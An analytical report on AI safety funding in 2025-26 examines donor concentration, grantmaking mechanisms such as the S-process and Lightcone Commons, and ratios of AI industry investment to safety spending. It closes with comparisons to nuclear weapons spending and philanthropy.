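Some of the field's separate funders rely on the same donor. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money, and in 2026 Moskovitz also became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second funder, providing $29.03 million of its main round alongside Jaan Tallinn's $34.10 million. He also offered Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. These sums barely raise his share of the whole field's funding, but they make the alternatives to Coefficient less independent. If a group lost Coefficient's support and applied to the Survival and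 Flourishing Fund's main round, different evaluators would read its application, but 46% of the money would still come from Moskovitz.

An organization with many supporters can still depend heavily on one of them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, names five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and says that diversified funding makes it more resilient. One of the five, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge. The full $919,000 is about 3% of $30 million. The announcement doesn't give the other four supporters' shares, so it is hard to tell how well FAR.AI would survive the loss of its largest supporter.

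### Staff, advisers and small-grant programmes

Coefficient Giving's staff usually find grantees through their own research instead of waiting for applications. A grantmaker investigates an organisation, often encourages it to propose a larger budget, and recommends an amount. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved $10 million to help him establish an AI safety institute.

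Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its growth. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, or about $23 million per person at $1 billion a year. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for those teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise stay unspent for longer. Recruiters have reason to make the job sound important, but the estimate is roughly in line with the $23 million average.

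This shortage favours large grants. A $20 million proposal doesn't take a hundred times as long to investigate as a $200,000 one, so a busy grantmaker can move more money by backing a few big organisations. Coefficient has passed some of the small-grant work to others. In September 2026 it transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact. By 1 November, BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000 and 95 career grants averaging about $59,000. It takes five days on average to decide on a rapid grant.

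Longview designs giving strategies for donors and recommends grants, but the donors decide where their money goes. Its advisory service is for people who give at least $1 million a year, while its private funds accept donors giving over $100,000. One of these funds, the Frontier AI Fund, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months.

Schmidt Sciences asks academics to compete for grants on a set topic, and awarded its 2025 funding to 27 projects. Manifund relies on regrantors, who can find small projects that a central team might miss, but each regrantor knows a limited number of people.

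### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has almost no grantmaking staff of its own. It invites outside evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, and combines their opinions with a calculation called the S-process. Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that the "S" stands for "simulation" and that Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method. A round works roughly as follows:

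1. **Entry.** An applicant first seeks a speculation grant, a quick award from one of about 40 people who hold budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each. Winning one guarantees that the recommenders can consider the application in the main round.
2. **Valuing each dollar.** Every recommender draws a curve for each application, showing how valuable the next dollar would be after the applicant has received a given amount. A curve normally falls, because the first $100,000 might hire a key researcher while the tenth merely adds to reserves.
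3. **Discussion.** Recommenders meet, argue about applications on which they differ, and revise their curves.
4. **Weighing the recommenders.** The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, to decide how much money each should direct.
5. **Allocation.** The algorithm takes each recommender in turn and gives a small amount of that person's money to whichever application the person now values most. It repeats this until the money runs out.
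6. **Final decisions.** The funder can adjust the results before the fund publishes them and arranges payment.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $300,000 each to direct, in steps of $100,000. These are the values they place on each applicant's first, second and third $100,000:

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 7, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Training course | 6, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 1 |
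| Policy journal | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 5, 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, a grant she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to the journal, which he values at 9. On her second turn, Ana funds the laboratory again because she values its next $100,000 at 7 and the course's first $100,000 at 6. Ben funds the journal again, at a value of 5. On her third turn, Ana funds the course because another $100,000 for the laboratory would now be worth only 4 to her. Ben also values the course most at this point and funds it, but he values his contribution at 3 because Ana has already paid for the first $100,000. All three applicants end up with $200,000.

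The journal got its money even though Ana saw no value in it, because an applicant to the S-process needs only one enthusiastic supporter with money left to direct. A panel that required agreement would have turned the journal down. In one real case from 2025, PIBBSS, a research group that compares AI with biological and social systems, received a recommendation of $1,014,000. The three recommenders in the "Freedom Track", one of two specialised panels that ran beside the main one, contributed $1,002,000 of that, and the six main recommenders contributed $12,000.

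This makes it easier to fund unusual ideas, but one badly mistaken enthusiast can also be enough to get a bad project funded. To partly offset this risk, the fund adds an imaginary evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. Its curves determined how about a tenth of the 2025 money was allocated, with none going to PIBBSS.

Applicants who accepted part of their award as a matching pledge received a higher evaluation, since each dollar from the fund would bring in money from others. All but $20,000 of the PIBBSS recommendation was a matching pledge, so the Freedom Track's support did not guarantee that the group would receive a million dollars.

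The method divides decisions among a dozen people, but the funder still decides how much money each of them can direct. The fund had expected the three Freedom Track recommenders to direct $2–4 million in 2025, but they directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six main recommenders.

The obvious weakness of the method is how little time recommenders have for each application. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) describes Zvi Mowshowitz's fourth round as a recommender. The 2026 round had over 200 applications even after a first filter, and the fund expected each recommender to work about 30 hours. That allows about nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz spent longer and still felt short of time, though he remained positive about the method overall. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, a separate organisation that helps the fund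 with its rounds, has acknowledged that the 2026 process caused confusion and delays.

### Lightcone Commons, a version for many funders

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a variant in July 2026. It is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year, and funders can join or leave until they commit to their final amounts. They can follow one evaluator, divide their money among several, bring their own evaluator, or choose projects directly.

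*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes the calculation in terms of a "funding order", in which each participant states which project should receive money first, and how much it should receive before the next one becomes equally good. If several participants want to fund the same project, they divide the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Habryka gives the case of one funder willing to bring a project up to $100,000 and another willing to go to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If the first had a $10 million budget and the second $5 million, the first would pay about $67,000 in total and the second about $83,000.

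Sharing costs by a fixed rule addresses a common problem among donors. When two funders like the same project, each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay, or both may unknowingly pay in full. On the platform, funders can see what the others intend to give and adjust their own amounts. The round ends only after everyone has approved the final allocation, and a funder who then fails to pay within two months can't take part again.

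Lightcone Commons also lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, which should reduce the time pressure that Mowshowitz described. Nobody can veto what other funders support. Projects that can't wait can apply to "direct grantors", who can pay immediately and recover their money from any grant the project receives in the next round.

Evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their recommendations, and the platform charges another 3%, with reductions for large funders. On a $45 million round, the full fees would come to $2.25 million. Paying evaluators lets them spend more time on the work than volunteers could. But the fee also rewards them for attracting money, and a funder may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

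The first round grew quickly, from an expected $15–25 million at launch to about $45 million, but the platform had published no results by 1 November. The platform has so far added few new large donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the $24 million or so on Habryka's tentative list of funders. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, and most of the rest came from funds already active in AI safety.

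### What governments and companies spend

The public money that appears in funding lists is small compared with these sums. AI Forge, an American programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, pays for university work on subjects such as interpretability and control. Its current one-year awards are about $1.5 million each, less than a hundredth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is worth over £27 million, only part of which is public money. ARIA, a British public research agency, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others in a call for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, worth up to $10 million in total.

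These programmes can't stand for all government spending in the table, because they pay outside researchers, while the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also employ their own technical staff. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that philanthropy should build up expertise that regulators could later hire. Berger runs the largest philanthropy in the field, so he has an interest in arguing for a larger philanthropic role, but public pay scales make it difficult to compete with AI companies for researchers.

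Companies disclose some of what they give to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. The Forum had distributed most of the money by the end of 2025 and now appears to be winding the fund down. In September 2026 Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, committed $5 million to safety research.

Much less is known about safety spending inside the companies that build frontier AI. The 2023 overview discussed above put it at $32 million a year, which was largely a guess. Updating that estimate would require current headcounts and pay, and a rule for dividing computing costs between safety and ordinary product development. The total could be large, since a company with 200 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing would spend $200 million a year, as much as Longview hoped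 to direct in 2026.

If all companies together spent $500 million on AI safety research, adding that money to the 2026 total would lower Coefficient's share from 54% to about 43%. The lower share would be a fairer measure of who pays for the research. But an independent group that tests AI companies' systems, or campaigns for laws to restrain those companies, couldn't replace a lost Coefficient grant with the salaries the companies pay their own staff.

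## How much more is invested in AI than in reducing its risks?

Four American technology companies put about $720 into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025 for every dollar that philanthropists committed to AI safety. In 2026 the figure should be about $390. Both ratios use capital expenditure, the broadest common measure of AI investment. The 2025 figure falls to about $40 if it counts only what OpenAI and Anthropic spent on research and training, and it would fall further if the companies' own safety work were added to the philanthropic funding.

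### What Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spend

Large technology companies regularly tell investors how much capital expenditure to expect for the year, a forecast called guidance. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collects the guidance of the four biggest spenders:

| Company | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
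| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| **Total** | **$640 billion or more** | **$720–740 billion** |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's comparison of recent spending with 2024 implies about $250 billion for that year, so the 2026 figure is nearly three times the 2024 total. By the end of September 2026, the companies had spent over $515 billion, more than two-thirds of the figure for the year. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter. Guidance for 2026 rose by about $90 billion between January and October, which is nearly fifty times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety that year.

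Other counts are slightly lower. The Financial Times put third-quarter spending at $207 billion, as reported by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Almost all the difference is because Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which spread payments for equipment over several years.

Much of this money does not go into developing frontier AI. Amazon is the clearest case, because it also runs a large retail and delivery business. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or about 65%. (Fitzgerald's text puts the share above 73%, which doesn't match his dollar figures.) AWS also spends some of this on ordinary computing, such as hosting websites and company databases.

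Alphabet reported that the vast majority of its $51.4 billion in capital expenditure for the quarter went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. About 65% of that infrastructure spending bought servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% paid for data centres. This breakdown doesn't show how Alphabet uses the servers, which could train a new model, answer searches or run another company's software. Meta told investors that its Muse model is very compute-intensive to run, but running a finished model for users is separate from developing the next one. None of these disclosures separates frontier training from other uses, so any percentage given for its share of capital expenditure is a guess.

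The four-company total also leaves out some relevant spending. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) includes Oracle and reports $230.4 billion for the latest quarter, or about $2.5 billion a day. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua, though some of that will presumably pay for rockets and satellites. The four-company total excludes Chinese companies as well.

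### Investors' money and the developers' own budgets

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had together raised about $94 billion by October 2025. Even if they had raised all of it that year, it would be only about a third of the US total, so most of the investment probably went to other companies.

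Stanford HAI compares the private total for 2025 with the $20.4 billion that the US government awarded in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. The private total is 14 times as large as that sum, and about 170 times the government's annual average of $1.7 billion. The government money pays for AI work in general, so it can't be used to estimate public spending on safety.

Frontier developers' research budgets are the spending closest to the activity that worries people in AI safety. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified, and published the details in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at $19.18 billion, 56% of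 the company's $34 billion in costs. Most of the rest went on serving customers and on sales and marketing.

Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which drew on an early copy, reports operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The company filed the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. From that version, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates how much computing went on training, research and internal use:

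- at least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 (52%)
- at least $5.93 billion of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 (66%)

Applying those two percentages to all of 2025 gives roughly $3.8–4.9 billion. Adding OpenAI's research and development brings the total for the two companies to about $23.5 billion.

This sum may be too low or too high. It leaves out the pay of Anthropic's researchers and everything spent by Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose costs are included in the accounts of larger businesses. But OpenAI's reported research spending presumably includes ordinary product development and the company's own safety research.

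Adding the research budgets to capex or private investment would count some money more than once. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic has promised to pay at least $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google for computing power, whether or not it uses that power. The cost of building the data centres needed to supply it appears in Amazon's and Google's capex.

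Promises of this kind produce the largest figures. Hindustan Times reports a Bloomberg count of $417 billion in computing commitments by Anthropic since the end of 2025. Reuters gives $518 billion in planned obligations, and Tom's Hardware reaches roughly $800 billion by adding up the deals named in the filing. The highest figure is more than 1,400 times the philanthropic total for 2025, but that ratio compares a single year of philanthropy with contracts that run for as long as ten years, some of which allow Anthropic to withdraw.

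### Working out the ratio

The headline ratio divides the four companies' capex by the sum of the thirteen funders' AI safety giving:

- 2025: $410 billion ÷ $0.566 billion ≈ 720
- 2026: $730 billion ÷ $1.852 billion ≈ 390

Philanthropic giving is expected to more than triple between the two years, while capex rises by 78%, so the ratio of capex to giving falls by almost half. But because capex started from a far larger base, the gap in dollars still grows, from about $409 billion to about $728 billion.

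The range in the companies' guidance hardly affects the 2026 ratio, which would be 389 at $720 billion and 400 at $740 billion. The philanthropic total is much less certain because it includes targets and plans. If Coefficient Giving committed its expected $1 billion and every other funder gave half of what Manifund expects, the ratio would be about 510.

The ratio will narrow if philanthropists commit more than $1.01 billion in 2026, the amount at which $730 billion would again be 720 times as large. Coefficient's forecast alone is almost that much, so the ratio seems fairly likely to narrow when measured by commitments.

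This conclusion is less certain for money that researchers can spend within the year. Several of the largest awards of 2026 cover two or three years. If the average award covered two years in 2026 and one year in 2025, safety groups would have about $0.93 billion of the 2026 money to spend per year, and the ratio would have widened to nearly 790. That assumption may exaggerate the change, because some of the 2025 awards also covered several years, but nobody has published the payment schedules needed to check.

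Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027. Philanthropists would then need to commit about $2.5 billion just to keep the ratio the same.

### How far a different count moves it

Capex is a poor measure of frontier development, and philanthropy is only part of safety spending, so the next table uses different measures of both for 2025. The last column adds $500 million for safety work inside companies. Companies don't publish a figure, so this is the same illustrative sum used above in the discussion of Coefficient's share.

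| What counts as AI investment in 2025 | Amount | Dollars per philanthropic dollar | With $500 million of company safety work added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of the four companies | $410 billion | 720 | 380 |
| US private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | 510 | 270 |
| A quarter of the capex (an assumption, for illustration) | $102.5 billion | 180 | 96 |
| OpenAI's research and development plus Anthropic's training and research computing | About $23.5 billion | 42 | 22 |
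| OpenAI's research and development alone | $19.18 billion | 34 | 18 |

The highest ratio is 40 times the lowest, mostly because they define AI investment differently. In every case, investment far exceeds spending on reducing risks. For the two-company ratio to fall to 10 to 1, AI companies would need to have spent about $1.8 billion on safety work in 2025, more than three times what all philanthropists gave.

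That is possible, because a company could report a very large number if it counted all the work that makes its models both safer and easier to sell, though it might report a small one if it counted only research with no commercial use. The 2023 overview of AI safety funding gives a rough guess of $32 million for all companies. Adding that to the 2025 total would lower the capex ratio only from 720 to about 690.

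The trend also depends on the measure used. Between 2024 and 2025, commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding from Coefficient, the largest safety funder, grew about 2.1 times, while the four companies' capex grew about 1.6 times. But OpenAI's research and development spending grew 2.5 times. Anthropic's computing for training and research grew nearly five times between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while all philanthropic giving is forecast to grow 3.3 times over the full year. Safety funding may therefore be catching up with data centre construction while falling further behind the frontier developers.

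### Ice cream

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord wrote that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on making sure its own technologies do not destroy it. The ice cream figure is a market research firm's estimate of $60 billion in worldwide sales for 2018. Ord compared this with money aimed at existential risk, which for AI safety came to tens of millions of dollars.

Ord's claim still holds for AI safety, since the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 is about 3% of $60 billion. It also holds if we add 80,000 Hours' deliberately high estimate of $10 billion for preventing catastrophic pandemics, but not if we count everything the world spends on disease outbreaks, which was around $130 billion in 2024. The claim is therefore true only of spending aimed at the very worst outcomes, which is what Ord meant but not always how people understand it.

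The $60 billion spent on ice cream comes to about $8 per person. People buy ice cream for themselves and enjoy it at once, whereas protection from extinction is a public good. The comparison therefore vividly illustrates how little people pay for public goods, but it does not show how safety spending compares with investment in AI, because ice cream is not a risky technology.

### The 10,000 to 1 figure

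Campaigners for more AI safety work often credit Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with the estimate that the world spends $10,000 on making AI more powerful for every dollar it spends on making AI safe. People usually quote the figure without a date or the two totals behind it, so it can be tested only by working out what those totals would have to be.

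If investment means the $410 billion of capex in 2025, the 10,000-to-1 ratio implies that the world spent $41 million on safety that year. That is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate for 2019, but philanthropists alone gave about fourteen times as much in 2025. At that level of giving, the ratio would require $5.7 trillion of annual AI investment. For 2026, the ratio implies $73 million of safety spending, less than half of Coefficient's single grant to the alignment organisation Resolution.

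Russell's ratio of 10,000 to 1 is at least ten times too high for total spending in 2025 or 2026. It could come from combining a recent investment figure with an old safety figure, or from comparing OpenAI's planned spending of around $1 trillion, which covers many years, with $100 million of safety research in one year. It could also come from a very strict definition of safety research that excludes most of what the thirteen funders support, and Russell may have had such a definition in mind.

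### Less than the labs spend in a day

In its announcement of the *State of AI Report 2025*, an annual survey of the industry, Air Street Press (2025) claimed that 11 major American safety organisations would spend $133 million that year, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". The announcement does not name the labs or give a daily figure, but the claim can be checked against the two companies' accounts for 2025, which came out later.

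OpenAI's costs of $34 billion come to about $93 million a day, and Anthropic's $12.65 billion to about $35 million. Together they spent about $128 million a day, slightly less than the $133 million the 11 organisations spent in the year. Adding any third large developer would almost certainly take the daily total past that figure. The claim is about right for the leading labs as a group, but wrong for either company alone.

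In business, "burn" more often means the money a company loses than the money it spends. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by about $21 billion and Anthropic's by about $8 billion, a combined $79 million a day. By that definition, the 11 organisations' budgets would have covered the two companies' burn for about 40 hours.

The "less than a day" comparison uses the $133 million figure, which covers only 11 organisations in one country, not all AI safety work. The thirteen funders committed $566 million in 2025 to groups in many places, including universities. That sum would pay for about four and a half days of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined spending.

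### One planeload of safety staff

Some writers compare people instead of money. Olson (2026) suggested in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Olson called this a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies.

A large airliner carries about 300 passengers, equal to about 6% of Anthropic's staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share would be much smaller for all frontier developers together. Both workforces include salespeople and lawyers, though, and a fairer comparison would count only the researchers and engineers who make models more capable.

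When a safety researcher leaves a charity for a better-paid company job, spending on safety rises even if the work stays the same. This is a serious fault in ratios based on money, and headcounts avoid it. But a headcount can miss a real change, because a researcher who gains access to a company's models and chips can run experiments that were impossible before.

Job titles also make safety staff hard to count. An engineer who stops outsiders from stealing a model might count as safety staff at one company and as ordinary security staff at another. Many researchers work on both a model's abilities and its reliability in the same week. Two careful people could easily count safety staff from the same list of employees and get totals that differ several-fold.

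### Do ratios between unlike things mean anything?

The main objection to these spending ratios is that AI development needs expensive chips and buildings, while safety research is mostly thinking. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was about $1.7 million per person it employed in September, while career grants from BlueDot Impact average $59,000. If a good safety researcher needs only a salary and a modest amount of computing, the field could employ everyone suited to the work for a tiny fraction of what data centres cost.

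Capex and grants also pay for things that last for different lengths of time. A salary pays for one year's work, while Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty. If we treat all of its third-quarter capex as technical infrastructure and spread it over those lifetimes, the $51.4 billion becomes about $6–8 billion a year. Comparing annual depreciation with annual grants would therefore give a lower ratio than the headline one, especially while companies are building so quickly.

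There is a deeper difficulty for anyone using the ratio to argue for more donations. What matters to a donor is how much good the next dollar would do, and the ratio doesn't measure that. The assumption of logarithmic returns introduced earlier makes this exact. Suppose the good done by total safety spending *S* is

*k* × ln(*S*),

where *k* stands for how much there is to gain. The next dollar then does *k*/*S* worth of good. Industry spending appears nowhere in that expression. When safety funding rises from $0.566 billion to $1.852 billion and *k* stays the same, the next dollar does about 31% as much good as before, whether capex doubled or collapsed in the meantime.

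Investment can still matter by changing *k*. If $730 billion of capital expenditure brings dangerous systems closer, safety work now may be more valuable, or less valuable if too little time remains for the research to be useful. Either way, the case for giving depends on a claim about how investment affects risk, and that claim needs other evidence.

Safety spending doesn't need to grow in step with investment either. Discovering a method for detecting deception in AI models costs the same whether one company uses it or ten. But using the method to check every answer a model gives takes more chips as more people use the model. If safety turned out to depend mainly on that kind of checking, we should expect its cost to rise with the size of the industry, and a very high ratio of investment to safety spending would be worrying.

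Defenders of the comparison can reply that it shows whose priorities get the most resources. This matters in practice because safety groups and AI companies compete for chips and for many of the same researchers. A company with a $19 billion research budget can outbid any charity for staff. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. Any chip time the company gives to safety research is therefore time it could have sold.

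The share of a developer's computing that goes to safety research would be a fairer measure for chips. It compares computing only with computing, so it would avoid the objection that hardware is expensive and labour is cheap. But Anthropic runs its computing as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides it between training, research and serving customers, so outsiders cannot work out the safety share.

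The reply is right about bargaining power, but the spending is weaker evidence of what people in the industry value. Companies buy chips because they expect customers to pay for the results, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Nobody receives comparable revenue for lowering the risk of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the whole industry to slow the release of new capabilities, yet the company later launched Opus 5.5 in September. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. An executive can be sincerely worried and still spend this way if stopping would mean losing customers to rivals.

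The ratio could also fall without any increase in safety funding. In a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the biggest data centre builders to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If the four companies halved their 2026 capital spending, the ratio would fall from 390 to about 200.

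## How does the comparison look for biotechnology and nuclear weapons?

The ratio is higher for nuclear weapons than for AI. The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on these weapons in 2025, about 2,500 times what philanthropists gave in an average year between 2014 and 2020 to reduce nuclear risks. The highest AI ratio for 2025 was about 720. Biotechnology's ratio is much lower, and it drops below one if all public spending on disease outbreaks counts as protection.

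### What nuclear-armed states spend

The figure for nuclear weapons spending comes from *Premeditated* (2026), the latest annual count by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The United States spent $69.2 billion, more than the other eight nuclear-armed states combined. China spent an estimated $13.5 billion, Britain $12.6 billion, Russia $9.5 billion and France $7.7 billion. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea together spent about $6.2 billion. ICAN reports a 19% increase over 2024, but the dollar increase it gives, $16.8 billion, is a rise of about 16%.

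China publishes no reliable figures, so ICAN assumes the country spends 4% of its military budget on nuclear weapons, in line with outside estimates from 2011 and 2020. If the true share were 2% or 8%, the total for the nine states would be about $112 billion or $132 billion. Even a large error in China's share would make little difference to a ratio in the thousands.

American spending on nuclear weapons will probably keep rising. ICAN cites a Congressional Budget Office projection of $946 billion for 2025–2034, an average of nearly $95 billion a year.

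### What philanthropists give

The figure for philanthropy is older and less certain. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, using data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes annual totals from the same data that fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. ICAN's 2025 figure is about 1,400 times the 2018 total and about 4,400 times the 2021 total.

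The totals also seem to change as foundations report more grants, since another source gives the same tracker's 2018 total as $51.9 million. The low 2021 figure may therefore be incomplete.

Companies that build nuclear weapons paid lobbyists in France and the United States more than $138 million in 2025, according to ICAN. That is about three times what philanthropists gave in an average year, by Toma's figures. Much of the lobbying probably concerned other business, because companies such as Boeing and Airbus earn less than 1% of their revenue from nuclear weapons. Moorhouse, Harris and colleagues estimated in *What if the 1% gave 10%?* that $6 billion would permanently quadruple nuclear philanthropy. The nine nuclear-armed states spend that much on their arsenals in less than three weeks.

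### Why did the MacArthur Foundation leave?

Nuclear philanthropy recently lost its largest donor, the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports $100 million in grants between 2015 and 2020, building on $460 million over three decades.

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field range from a third to a half. By Toma's figures, MacArthur gave about $15 million of the $47 million a year, or 32%. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* quotes two higher estimates: 54% of $51.9 million in 2018, and 45% of an $81 million field. At those percentages, MacArthur would have granted $28 million and $36 million in a year, far above its average, probably because it made several large awards in those years. A third is therefore the better estimate of what the field lost in a typical year.

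The MacArthur Foundation reviewed its nuclear programme in late 2020 and announced in early 2021 that it would leave the field earlier than it had planned. It committed a final $30 million for 2021–2023 to help grantees adjust. It made its last grants in 2022, and the programme was due to close in December 2023.

The foundation had two very ambitious goals. It wanted stronger and more stable treaties and institutions governing nuclear weapons by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that fuel nuclear weapons, by 2030. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *Nuclear Challenges*, evaluated the programme after it had made 228 grants to 88 organisations. They found no evidence that the system was becoming stable enough for the later goals to succeed.

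Grantees had some smaller successes. They contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to workable plans for Japan's surplus plutonium. They also kept communication channels open between rival governments while several treaties collapsed. The evaluators called much of this progress "palliative", meaning it slowed a decline without reversing it. MacArthur concluded that its grants offered no clear path, or "line-of-sight", to either goal.

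That was a good reason to give up the two goals but a weaker one to leave the field. Slowing a decline could easily be worth $18 million a year if it made nuclear war even slightly less likely. Progress towards a treaty is a poor measure of that benefit, and the chance of war is very hard to measure directly.

Another large foundation, Hewlett, left the nuclear field before MacArthur did. It began a nuclear programme in 2008 and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). Both foundations had meant their programmes to be temporary, and temporary funding makes it hard for grantees to build careers or institutions.

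### What has replaced MacArthur's money?

New donors seem to have replaced only part of MacArthur's funding. Longview Philanthropy opened a nuclear programme in December 2021 and expected to make up to $10 million in initial grants. Assuming those grants, Toma estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave the field about $5 million a year short. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Longview replaced the $10 million figure with a note that the amount was undecided while it looked for new funders. Longview did not mention FTX in the note.

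Longview then joined Carnegie Corporation of New York, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens to form the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. It started with $10.2 million to distribute over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the first round drew nearly 500 applicants and awarded a total of $5.44 million to 12 projects. One project will use public sources to estimate the size of China's nuclear programme, and another will study how inspectors could verify the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

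Carnegie contributed to eight of the 12 projects. It was already the second-largest nuclear funder before MacArthur left, so the consortium's money is not all new. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists separate grants to 20 organisations, announced on the same day. The two sets of awards come to $13.6 million at most, less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. Other foundations also fund this work, so this is not a total for the field.

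The organisations that depended on MacArthur have had mixed success finding other donors. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) followed ten core groups through the final grants. Nearly half found some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees in a related programme observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, partly because money was short.

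Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium received more than $68 million of promising proposals in its first round, over 12 times what it awarded. This suggests that the field could use much more money. But Longview is raising money for the fund, and a promising proposal may not be worth its cost.

### How government work on nuclear risk changes the ratio

Governments pay for most of the work that reduces nuclear risks. They employ diplomats who negotiate arms treaties, inspectors who check that civilian reactors are not supplying weapons programmes, and guards for plutonium stores. 80,000 Hours has guessed that the world spends $1–10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risks, including government money. By that estimate, spending on the weapons is about 12 to 120 times spending on risk reduction, compared with 2,500 times philanthropic spending alone.

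Counting public money also changes how much MacArthur's exit should matter to another donor. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that returns are logarithmic, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. Counting only philanthropy, a fall from $47 million to $32 million makes the next dollar 47% more valuable. If government money does the same job as philanthropic money, and the two total about $4 billion, losing the same $15 million makes the next dollar only 0.4% more valuable.

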